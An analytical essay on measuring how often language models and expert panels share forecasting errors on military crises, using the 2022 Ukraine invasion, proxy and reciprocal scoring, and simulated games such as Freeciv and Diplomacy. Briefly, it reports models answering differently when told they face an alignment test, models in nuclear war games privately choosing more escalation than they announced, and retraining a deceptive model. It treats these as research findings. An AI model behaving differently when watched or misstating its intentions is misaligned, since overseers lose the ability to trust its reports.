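Expert panels have sometimes answered questions that later resolved. The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) Project at the College of William & Mary polls international relations scholars. In February 2014 it asked them, "Will Russian military forces intervene in response to the political crisis in Ukraine?" Only 14% of the 905 scholars said yes, according to an analysis on the political science site Good Authority. The poll closed at the end of 27 February, and Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol the next day. Some of the other 86% chose "don't know" rather than predicting peace, but "yes" can't have been the most common answer.

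Between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, TRIP asked half of its sample about Ukraine again and the other half a similar question about Taiwan. *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022) gives the results for both questions.

| Question | Yes | No | Don't know | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia use new military force in Ukraine in the next year? (378 answers) | 55.8% | 20.1% | 24.1% | Yes |
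| Will China use military force against Taiwan in the next year? (341 answers) | 10.6% | 68.6% | 20.8% | No |

The majority was right both times. However, the Ukraine question covered any Russian attack on Ukraine's military, or on any part of the country where Russian forces were not yet active. A limited attack on Ukrainian troops would have made "yes" correct, so we can't tell from the poll how many scholars expected the full-scale invasion that began on 24 February 2022.

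Three questions are far too few to estimate how often expert majorities are wrong, but they show that most of a large panel can be wrong about an attack that is days away.

### Choosing a panel and keeping its disagreements

The choice of experts can change the answer. In the 2014 poll, scholars who studied international security or Russia and Eastern Europe were more likely to expect Russia to intervene, while those at the 25 top-ranked institutions were the least likely. Realists, who emphasise power, did better than Liberals, who put more trust in international law and institutions. Of 150 scholars who did not study law or institutions and were either Liberals or Constructivists (who emphasise norms and identities), only 7% expected the intervention.

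Choosing a panel on this evidence alone would be a mistake. As Good Authority points out, people who see an intervention behind every crisis would have looked prescient. A record over many resolved questions is a better guide, but using it again relies on the transfer assumption, and experts who forecast border crossings well may not judge intentions well.

Experts also disagree with each other, and a single majority label doesn't show how much. On the 2022 Ukraine question the label would be "yes", as it would if all 378 scholars had said yes, but two scholars drawn at random from that panel would have given the same answer only about 41% of the time. The label also doesn't show whether undecided scholars were counted, and leaving them out raises the "yes" share from 56% to 74%.

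A majority label loses more information about expert agreement when the question asks for recommendations. The same poll asked what the United States should do if Russia attacked, and let scholars choose several responses. About 90% chose sanctions, 73% chose sending more arms to Ukraine, 41% chose cyberattacks on Russian forces, and 2% chose direct military operations against them. Suppose two models recommend cyberattacks and two others recommend direct military operations. Scored against the majority label, each pair has made one shared error, even though 41% of the scholars agree with the first pair and only 2% with the second. Researchers can keep this information by reporting what share of the panel gave the same answer as the models whenever models depart together from the majority.

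Some of these disagreements may be about values. All the scholars worked in the United States, and about 60% of those who gave a party affiliation called themselves Democrats. A panel of Chinese or Russian scholars might recommend something else without either panel being wrong.

### Why many experts thought an invasion unlikely

Experts can also share errors, for some of the same reasons that models do. Driedger and Polianskii (2023), in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, reviewed what prominent analysts wrote between late 2021 and the invasion. Most of these analysts thought a full-scale invasion improbable. (This does not contradict the TRIP result, since the TRIP question covered smaller attacks and a different group of people.)

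The usual argument was that an invasion would bring heavy casualties, a difficult occupation, sanctions and isolation, and that these would threaten the government's hold on power. Russian leaders had plenty of information pointing to these consequences, so they would presumably not invade.

According to Driedger and Polianskii, the analysts were right that the costs would be enormous and that the warning signs were available to Moscow. But the analysts missed that the Russian government had become steadily more willing to take risks in its military operations since the mid-2000s, and that it was more confident than its information justified. For example, it left large reserves in Western institutions, where other governments promptly froze them.

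Three well-supported lines of research had suggested that the government would be cautious. They described a corrupt elite with profits to protect, a military that often avoided open war, and a government intent on its own survival. There was less evidence of risk-taking, and nobody had yet measured how risk-taking had changed over time. Driedger and Polianskii suggest that analysts relied too much on the facts and theories that came most easily to mind. Analysts who made better forecasts considered more causes and stated their assumptions openly.

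The two researchers knew the outcome when they looked for its causes, and they say that they too had thought an invasion unlikely. They did not draw a systematic sample of forecasts. Still, the reasoning they describe resembles that in the 1962 estimate on Cuba, in which analysts also relied on past Soviet caution and assumed that Moscow saw the consequences as they did.

### Mistakes that models learn from experts

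Language models learn about foreign policy partly from what experts write. If the experts are wrong, the models may learn the mistake, and an expert panel will then mark it as correct. For example, a researcher in January 2022 might have asked three models whether Russia would launch a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and scored their answers against the prevailing view in published expert analysis. If two models had answered "unlikely", repeating the argument that an invasion would do Russia more harm than good, and the third had expected an invasion, the researcher would have recorded no shared error between the first two and an error by the third. Russia invaded the next month.

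The effect on measured error can be large. Suppose a panel is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, and models A and B usually repeat its mistakes:

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Only A wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Only B wrong | 5 | 2 |
| Both models right | 65 | 1 |

Each model is actually wrong on 27 questions, and both are wrong on 20, which gives a phi of 0.64. Scored against the panel, each model has only 13 errors, the joint error rate is 6% and phi is 0.38, so the models look more accurate and more independent than they are. If the panel's mistakes fell mostly on questions the models got right, the measured joint error rate would be too high. For models trained on expert writing, errors shared with the panel seem more worrying, because scoring against the panel hides them.

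Adding experts to a panel doesn't make its consensus a better reference standard if the new members rely on the same evidence and theories. Unanimity doesn't either, since the experts may agree because they have all read the same research.

Experts can still judge how a model reached its answer, even when they can't be trusted to know the answer. They can look up some of its factual premises. For example, if a model's answer in January 2022 had relied on the claim that sanctions after 2014 had already hit Russia's oil and gas industry hard, a specialist could have pointed out that those sanctions largely exempted it.

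Reviewers can also check whether a model presents an assumption as a fact. Driedger and Polianskii quote one analyst who wrote that Putin "knows" the costs would be high, and another who expected restraint only if "Putin understands all this, as one hopes he does". A reviewer who agreed with both conclusions could still have preferred the second argument. If two models rest their answers on the same unsupported premise, a panel applying the evidence standard of error rather than the truth standard can record a shared flaw in reasoning without waiting for an outcome.

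Omissions are harder to catch. Reviewers in early 2022 might have noticed that a model ignored sanctions, but many would not have noticed that it left out Russia's growing appetite for risk, because they had overlooked that themselves. Reviewing a model's reasoning therefore reduces the blind spot but does not remove it.

### Experts and models in the same simulated crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) was one of the first direct comparisons between national security experts and language models. In the study, 214 experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, an American aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of Chinese militia boats. In the second, a new American weapon had misfired and caused casualties on the boats. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams playing the same game.

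The researchers found no statistically significant difference between GPT-3.5 and the experts in how often they chose 16 of the game's 21 possible actions. By the same test, GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. Every action counts equally in these totals, however. GPT-3.5 had the most matches but was also more likely than the other two models to fire on the Chinese boats.

All three models differed from the experts in some of the same ways. In the first move they chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and in the second they more often chose to increase defence production at home. These differences don't count as shared errors, because the researchers designed the game to have no best action. The models are also long out of date, and all three came from OpenAI.

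*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) later tested six newer models from different developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2. The models received the same briefings and options that graduate students had received in four training exercises, three of them about international tensions. They chose the students' action 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match about 17% to 33% of the time, and the second-round figures are no better than expected from guessing.

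The students were not experts, and each decision appears to have only one group's answer to compare with. Another group of students might have disagreed with the first as often as the models did. Solopova and colleagues state that their figures measure similarity to people's choices, not the quality of the decisions. They also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, as 0.41 among the models and 0.39 with the students included. They interpret this as a sign that the models resemble one another slightly more than they resemble people, but the gap is too small to establish much.

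The distance between models and a panel also depends on how researchers word the question. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 recent models how willing they would be, from 0 to 100, to start a war in 32 scenarios. The average was 20.7. When the prompt began with a sentence telling the models that this was a test of alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's score went down.

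Chupilkin did not survey any people. If an expert panel had averaged 15, most of the models would have seemed too willing to fight under the original wording and too cautious when the extra sentence was added. A comparison with experts therefore needs several wordings before anyone can treat a shared departure from the expert average as a property of the models.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

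When no outcome is available, some methods use other people's forecasts to score a forecaster. These methods build on proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, written here as 1 − (y − outcome)² for a forecast probability y, so that higher is better.

Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, replace the outcome with a stand-in forecast:

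score = 1 − (y − stand-in forecast)²

The "proxy" in proxy scoring is this stand-in forecast, not a proxy question. The researchers prove that this rule is proper if and only if the stand-in is unbiased. The stand-in forecast may be too high for some events and too low for others, but it must average 30% across events with a true probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability.

Forecasts can be scored against a stand-in for the real outcome. In one test, using 5,728 forecasts by 426 people from a geopolitical tournament, the stand-in was the average forecast pushed away from 50%, so that an average of 70%, for example, became about 84%. Scores based on this stand-in predicted who would be accurate on other questions almost as well as scores based on real outcomes.

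The condition about bias fails when forecasters share an error. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance of an attack, but a common misreading has led to a stand-in of 10%. A forecaster who says 60% scores 0.75, while one who repeats the misreading and says 10% scores a perfect 1.

Reciprocal scoring is a related method for questions that nobody can resolve. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two separate teams, and pay each person for being close to the other team's median forecast. They hope that the best way to predict careful forecasters is to work out the right answer.

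In one illustration of this incentive, three people win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these figures is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that one person always does the serious modelling, and expects such modelling to lead to the same figure, the others can win only by doing it too.

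A more general version of the argument gives each forecaster a private reading of the true value θ. The readings are unbiased, and their errors are independent. If a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others, the best forecast is

f = (α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

The forecaster has no reason to expect the others' average to differ from the truth, so the forecaster's guess for each is the private reading, and reporting it honestly is the best strategy.

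Now suppose every reading is too high by the same amount b. Nobody can see this, so everyone reports honestly, the teams converge on θ + b, and they earn excellent scores. If one forecaster discovers the mistake and expects the others to keep making it, the same formula gives

f = θ + b × π / (α + π)

Someone who cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth should therefore report a figure that includes three-quarters of the known error. A larger prize increases that share.

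Karger and colleagues recognise this as one of four ways their method can fail, and they propose recruiting forecasters with good records. A second problem is that forecasters may ignore private information if they think the other team lacks it. The researchers suggest large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. In a crisis, though, the decisive fact may be a secret that one government holds, and a larger team would not find it. The other two problems are laziness and collusion, which organisers can reduce by monitoring participants and keeping teams anonymous.

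Expert consensus has worked well as a reference standard on questions that resolve. In a randomised experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and the oil price. The researchers offered one group prizes for being close to the outcomes and another for being close to superforecasters' forecasts. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the two groups' medians were nearly identical, at −0.53 and −0.52. A group with no reward for accuracy had a median of −0.34. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group rewarded for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than the group rewarded for matching outcomes.

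In a second study, from August 2020, two teams of strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change the number of COVID-19 deaths in the United States. The teams had no contact, but their rankings of the policies for 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were moderately low. The median forecast across both teams for 2020 without new policies was 280,000 deaths, but the country reported almost 379,000, which was near the 75th percentile of the forecasts. Nobody can score the estimated policy effects this way, because most of the policies never took effect as described. Seven of the 19 participants who completed a later survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

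### Models that predict one another

These methods seem convenient for language models, which can produce thousands of forecasts of each other's answers, but the forecasts may not carry information about the truth. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked five open models to answer yes/no questions and to predict what percentage of language models would answer yes. The predictions closely matched the models' votes, but the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were correct.

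The researchers used these predictions to test a rule called Surprisingly Popular, which picks the answer that gets more votes than people expected. The rule comes from the same line of research as the Bayesian truth serum, a method in which people give their own answer, predict everyone else's, and are rewarded for answers that turn out more common than predicted.

The standard example asks whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% of others will too. The other 20% correctly say no, but they know the mistake is common and predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for no. Since 20% actually say no, that answer is "surprisingly popular", and the rule selects it even though most people voted yes.

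The rule needs a minority that knows the truth and also foresees the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found no reliable sign of such a minority among their models. On 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, choosing the opposite of what the rule picked was right 80% of the time. On the other three sets of questions, the opposite choice did about as well as chance. (An appendix describes the Humanity's Last Exam result as a success for the rule, but the paper's model-by-model figures show that the rule did badly there.)

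The 80% figure calls for some caution because the models were already wrong on most of those 35 questions, so many ways of reversing their answers would have worked. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) also reports that the rule does worse than a majority vote for language models, and proposes an inverse version. But if the signal points away from the truth on only some kinds of question, nobody can know whether to reverse it on crisis judgments.

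Reciprocal Scoring would have the same problem if used on models. A model that is good at predicting other models can earn a high score by reproducing their shared errors, while a model that detects an error and reports a corrected judgment will lose points. The score also can't measure shared error, because it counts that error as accuracy. Recruiting models with good records, as the method requires, may not be enough, since Kim et al. and Goel et al. found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes.

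A more encouraging result comes from Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score a model by how much its answer helps a separate "expert" model, which can be small and weak, to predict a third model's answer:

score = log P(other answer, given this answer) − log P(other answer)

If reading the first model's answer raises the probability of the second model's answer from 25% to 50%, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often predict others' mistakes, while someone who is confused can't help anyone predict the right solution.

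Retraining a deceptive model with these scores as the reward restored most of the truthfulness it had lost in earlier training, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the model being trained. The scores also became more robust to deception as the size gap between the expert and the other models grew, whereas ordinary grading by a weak model became worse than guessing.

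This is consistent with the finding about shared mistakes, because deception is a different problem. A deceptive model gives an answer that differs from its honest one, and the method rewards it for giving the honest one instead. The method is mathematically guaranteed to make honest reporting an equilibrium, whether or not the honest answers are true. If several models have learned the same mistaken view of an adversary, their honest answers will help predict one another.

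The guarantee also assumes that all the models start from the same expectations about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that a large and varied pool of models can make up for differences in those expectations, but such a pool can't correct a mistake that all its models share. The method also only ranks models, so it would not give an error rate to put into the formula for q.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call scores based on other forecasters' judgments a "silver standard" and recommend trusting them only when they have been shown to work, for instance by predicting objective results. Researchers could apply that test to models by scoring their answers to resolved questions twice, once against the outcomes and once against other models' answers. Unless the models that best match their peers are also the most accurate, there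 is little reason to rely on peer scores in a crisis. Even then, researchers would still need to show that the same holds for questions about an adversary's intentions.

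## Simulated crises with known answers

Researchers can look inside a simulated crisis at any time, whereas the archives on a real one may open decades late or never. The simulation may be a computer model whose actors follow programmed rules, or a game between people or language models. Its designer can give one player a hidden aim, such as seizing an island, and ask models to infer it from the player's public behaviour. The designer can also save the simulation's state, change one decision and rerun it from that point. The rerun defines what would have happened, so the dispute over whether real counterfactuals have truth values doesn't arise.

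To score recommendations, the designer also has to state a goal, such as avoiding war for a year.

### Observing a mobilisation and ordering one

Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 simulated crises, a neighbour secretly plans to attack. The defending government often learns of the plan from its spies, so it mobilises in 160 of those 200 crises and in 80 of the other 800. Mobilising cuts the chance of war from 90% to 60% when the neighbour plans to attack, and raises it from zero to 5% otherwise.

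| Question | Notation | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be a war? | P(war) | 14% |
| Will there be a war, given that the government has mobilised? | P(war \| mobilised) | 42% |
| Will there be a war, given that it has not? | P(war \| not mobilised) | 5% |
| Will there be a war if the designer makes it mobilise in every crisis? | P(war \| do(mobilise)) | 16% |
| Will there be a war if the designer stops it from mobilising in any crisis? | P(war \| do(not mobilise)) | 18% |

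War follows mobilisation far more often than it follows inaction, because the government mostly mobilises when an attack is already coming. Yet forcing the government to mobilise makes war slightly less likely. A forecaster should treat an observed mobilisation as evidence about the neighbour's plans, but not one that the designer imposed. Two models that missed this difference would both advise against mobilising, and historical records alone might seem to support them.

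### FOCUS and Ground Truth

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used simulations to study claims about what would have happened in different circumstances. Analysts who review an intelligence failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, and that conclusion becomes a rule for the future. According to IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, little research had examined how accurate such claims are. Because nobody can rerun history, the programme had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations. IARPA says the programme helped analysts answer counterfactual questions correctly, but its summary gives no scores.

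DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested research methods rather than individual judgments in its Ground Truth programme. Four teams built artificial worlds with known causes, simulating a city, a financial system, a disaster response and a geopolitical conflict. Separate research teams collected data and ran experiments in these worlds, then had to explain what caused what, predict outcomes, and recommend actions to achieve a stated goal.

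Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues (2022) report in *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* that the two teams that took part throughout never found more than 27% of the true causal links in any world. Between 4% and 75% of their predictions fell within the acceptable range, as did 25% to 100% of their recommendations. In one round on the simulated city, the Johns Hopkins team got only 4% of its predictions within range but all of its recommendations. The recommendation test may have been easier, but the result is still a reason to measure joint error rates separately for forecasts and for advice. The geopolitical conflict would have been the most relevant case, but a problem with the simulation's results meant no one could score predictions or recommendations there.

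A third team applied its own methods to the data each of the other two had collected. In the geopolitical conflict, it got the same scores from both datasets, finding 7% of the relevant variables and none of the causal links. Researchers could do something similar with language models by giving two models the same file on a simulated crisis, then giving each a different file on that crisis. If the models make the same mistake with different files, the mistake is more likely to come from the models than from misleading evidence.

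### Forecasting a game of Freeciv

In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute released *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), a simulated counterpart to its real-world benchmark. It uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on the Civilization series, in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies, make treaties and fight. Programs played 11 games up to turn 60. A forecaster received a report of about 300 lines on each game, with maps, and answered questions about later turns. The researchers then continued the game to get the answers.

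Thirty models answered 4,655 yes/no questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether one civilisation would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. The nine models that the researchers examined most closely had almost no trouble reading the reports, with Brier scores below 0.032 on questions about turn 60. On questions about later turns, their scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, and always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

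The researchers also tested two interventions by copying a saved game and either switching a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. On average, each of the nine models forecast the altered world better after being told about the change, though the gains were small (0.013 to 0.062).

A placebo control tested whether conditional wording alone changes a model's forecasts. Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 0.169 without a conditional sentence and 0.165 with one that described no real change. It rose to 0.360 with the actual intervention, a switch to a republic. The model was therefore reacting to the content of the intervention, but not necessarily sensibly, since 0.360 is worse than always answering 50%. A study of shared error needs this control too, because two models that react alike to hypothetical wording might appear to share a mistaken belief about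 republics.

Across the 30 models, rankings in the game had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on ForecastBench's real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for questions about turn 90 but 0.17 for turn 210. These correlations measure whether the same models are accurate in the game and on ForecastBench, not which questions they get wrong. Models could rank identically on two benchmarks even if they shared most of their mistakes on one and few on the other.

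A second paper, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. It tested 24 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on a city simulator, an epidemic simulator and Freeciv. The models' combined scores had correlations of 0.90 and 0.86 with two real-world leaderboards, and 0.37 with a third, ForecastBench (95% interval −0.22 to 0.81). Neither paper's main results include an error correlation between models, but others could calculate one for the later test from the models' raw answers, which the researchers have released.

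### Running one position many times

The June paper scored each forecast against a single continuation of the game, so randomness in the outcome affected the scores, as it does with real events. For the November paper, the researchers replayed each saved position 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happens in 300 of those replays, its true chance is about 30%.

For a forecast f and a true chance t, the expected Brier score is

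(f − t)² + t(1 − t)

The first term is the forecaster's own squared error and the second is outcome noise. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 0.3, model A's forecast is 0.6 and model B's is 0.65.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the attack happens | 0.160 | 0.123 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.360 | 0.423 |
| Expected Brier score | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Outcome noise | 0.210 | 0.210 |
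| Model's own squared error | 0.090 | 0.123 |

The attack happens in 30% of runs. If the models are scored on one of those runs alone, both look better than a coin toss, and B looks better than A although its forecast is worse. Compared with the 30% frequency, A's forecast is 30 percentage points too high and B's is 35 points too high.

This position contributes the product of these two errors, 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, to a measure of shared error. If the errors were measured against single outcomes instead, their product would average 0.315, and two-thirds of that would be outcome noise.

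Measuring an error correlation requires many starting positions. Researchers would subtract the true chance from both forecasts for each position, then correlate the two sets of differences. To get a joint error rate, they could decide beforehand that any forecast more than 10 points off is wrong. By that rule, A and B are both wrong here. The estimate of a 30% chance has a margin of error of about 3 points with 1,000 runs, but about 9 points with 100 runs, which is too wide for a 10-point rule.

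The replays showed that all 24 models forecast too low on average on 750 Freeciv questions with true chances between 5% and 95%. The mean forecast was 31%, and the mean true chance was 50%. Spiro's three older models had the opposite bias on real questions, expecting too many events. In the city simulator, some models forecast too high and others too low. Researchers therefore can't assume that a bias found in one setting will have the same direction in another.

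The figures that Lee and colleagues report for these 750 questions also allow a rough estimate of the error correlation. On average, a model's forecasts had a variance of 0.050, the true chances had a variance of 0.075, and twice the covariance between them was 0.025. The variance of a model's errors is therefore 0.050 + 0.075 − 0.025 = 0.100. For two such models, the covariance of their errors is

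covariance of their forecasts + 0.075 − 0.025

Even if the two models' forecasts were unrelated, their errors would have a covariance of 0.050, which gives a correlation of 0.5. The correlation would be higher if their forecasts resembled each other. Much of this shared error arises because neither model could tell which events were likely.

Some of that ignorance may be unavoidable, because the replays start from the full saved game and the models get only a report. But in the epidemic simulator, a simple set of equations that used only numbers from the report forecast new infections better than 17 of the 24 models did, so missing information isn't always the explanation. In a crisis simulation, researchers could generate many worlds that fit the same report and run them all forward. The frequency of an outcome across those runs would be the best forecast anyone could make from the report,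 and a fairer standard for judging whether two models had misread it.

Replays can also settle conditional questions. In Freeciv, the researchers revealed one later fact, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and asked the same question again. When the fact mattered, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. In the epidemic simulator, the researchers imposed a vaccination campaign. Of the 23 models with complete answers, 22 forecast its results more accurately than they would have by reusing their forecasts for an epidemic without vaccines.

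### Planting an intention

To test whether models can read intent, researchers need a record of what each player was really planning. One design works as follows:

1. Before each turn, every player privately records a plan, such as "attack within three turns", "threaten but don't attack" or "undecided".
2. The players then exchange public messages and move their forces.
3. Researchers stop the game, remove the private plans and give the same public record to models from different developers.
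4. Each model estimates the chance that a given player has decided to attack.
5. Researchers score the estimates against the private plan, whatever happens next.

The answer key is then correct even if a threat deters a planned attack or a bluffing player later decides to attack. The test should also include pairs of games with similar public records but different plans. If two models answer "attack" for both games in a pair, they share an error on the bluff. But if the public records are identical, no reader could tell the games apart, so the error would not count against the models under the evidence standard.

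The board game Diplomacy fits this design well. Players negotiate, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, so anyone can check a promise against the order that followed. A player who breaks a promise may have lied or may have changed plans after making it. Identifying lies would require players to record whether each message was sincere when they sent it.

The nuclear crisis games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) already contain much of what is needed. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. On every turn, each model forecast its opponent's next action, publicly announced its own intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Scores for the actions ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for full nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

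In games without a deadline, these forecasts missed by an average of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to expect too little escalation and Gemini too much. But each model forecast only its own opponent, so no two models judged the same player at the same moment, and the results can't give a joint error rate. Payne has published the code and results, so researchers could remove the private reasoning, stop each game at a chosen turn and ask several models to forecast the same action.

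The games also show where shared errors might be concentrated. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time when it acted at a low level of escalation. At a middle level, which included some nuclear strikes, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Two judges who both believed Claude's announcements would therefore both be wrong on most middle-level turns but few low-level ones, and an average over all turns would partly hide this difference.

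Occasionally, the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive action and told only that player. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because of such an accident. The answer key should therefore use the chosen action for questions about intent and the resulting action for questions about events.

### Simpler actors than governments

The main objection to simulated crises is that their actors are too simple. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, and that skill at forecasting them may not carry over to adversaries who adapt as people do. Real governments also have rival factions, voters and officials who ignore orders.

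Language models are more flexible players, but they can differ from governments in other ways. Eight of the options in Payne's games were concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. A judge who expected a losing government to make a small concession would have been wrong every time, even though real governments do make concessions.

Defenders of simulations can reply that a shared error found in one is at least a real error. Both models had the same evidence, and both gave an answer that the recorded plan or the replays show to be wrong, so nobody has to trust an expert panel or guess what a leader was thinking. However, such an error doesn't show how often the models would fail together in a real crisis, and finding no shared errors in a simulation would give little reassurance.

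The 24 models may have forecast too low in Freeciv because they don't know how its computer players behave. That would still be a shared error, but it would have no bearing on a border crisis.

At least one shared error appeared both in a simulation and in real data. In Freeciv, models gave a figure that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then asked 28 models to forecast historical measles cases in US states. At 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the equivalent figure 82% of the time on average, and all 28 models set it too low. This is good evidence that some shared errors carry over from simulations to the real world, though measles forecasts don't have to account for deliberate deception, as crisis judgments may.

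To look for similar evidence about intent, researchers could put the same kinds of bluff into games between people, between language models and between rule-based programs, then ask the same models to judge every game. If two models misread the bluffs in all three kinds of game, the cause is more likely to be how they interpret threats than the quirks of one game.

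## Consistency tests that need no outcome

Suppose one official asks a model whether a neighbour will attack by 1 June, and it answers yes. Another official asks whether the neighbour will refrain from attacking until after that date, and it again answers yes. We can tell that one of those answers is wrong without waiting until June. Consistency tests detect sets of answers that cannot all be right.

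Consistency tests need no answer key, so they also work on judgments that never resolve. "A blockade would have prevented the war" and "the war would have happened despite a blockade" cannot both be true on either Lewis's or Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals. Recommendations can also contradict each other. No set of values makes a blockade both better and worse than the same air strike, even though people may disagree about how many lives an island is worth.

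A contradiction in one model's answers shows that the model made a mistake, but not that another model shares it.

### Pairs of claims with one true member

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana take that step in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Their method is simple:

1. Write pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72.
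2. Ask two models about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs on which both models accept both claims.

Each pair contains one false claim, so if two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is. The consistency floor is the share of pairs where this happens.

A model can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which the paper calls a flip. When two models accept the same false claim, there are four possibilities:

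shared error = both contradict themselves + only the first does and the second flips + only the second does and the first flips + both flip

Shared error here means the joint error rate q, measured only on the false claims. It is at least as large as the first term, the floor, because the other three terms can't be negative.

In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim on 10 of them. On 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. Shared error is therefore 10% and the floor is 6%, so the test certifies six shared errors and misses four. The hardest shared error to detect is a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Their answers look the same as those of two models that are both right, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair doesn't change the answers.

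Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the answers can raise the lower limit on shared error without assumptions about which claims are true. The best upper limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim, since any such claim might be false. If the two models in the example do this on 90 pairs, shared error could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

The researchers tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. For four of these, they could build pairs without the answer key. At first the floor seemed to detect most shared errors in the models' yes/no answers, 71% to 98% depending on the dataset. But the models said yes too readily, which made them more likely to accept both claims in a pair. After the researchers corrected for this, the floor detected 30% to 78%. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of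 the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the floor could certify only 2% to 11%.

They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. With one kind of probe, shared error was 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' own answers. It fell because the probes were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as the models' own. The floor detected only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors on the harder datasets. Training on both claims of each pair had made the probes' answers more consistent, so more of their shared errors were flips.

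Pairing models from different families helped very little:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first kind of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Shared error, first kind of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second kind of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Shared error, second kind of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

In the formula for q, the term p₁p₂ depends on the two error rates and not on their correlation. This term made up about half of the shared error, so the lower correlation reduced shared error by only about one percentage point. Shared error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs of models, so two governments would learn more about their risk by testing the two models they use than by relying on the developers' names.

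These models judged material such as number comparisons and film reviews without reasoning step by step. Newer models that reason first may give contradictory answers less often.

### A pair of claims about the use of force

For a crisis, the pair might be:

- "Between 1 and 31 May, State A's armed forces will fire at least one weapon at a target on State B's territory."
- "Between 1 and 31 May, State A's armed forces will not fire any weapon at a target on State B's territory."

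Researchers would give two models the same intelligence file and ask about each claim in a separate session.

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What follows, whatever happens in May |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | Both have accepted the same false claim |
| Neither claim | Neither claim | Both have rejected the same true claim |
| Both claims | Only "will fire" | The first is wrong, and the second shares its error if State A doesn't fire |
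| Only "will fire" | Only "will fire" | Both are right or both are wrong |
| Only "will fire" | Only "will not fire" | Exactly one is wrong |

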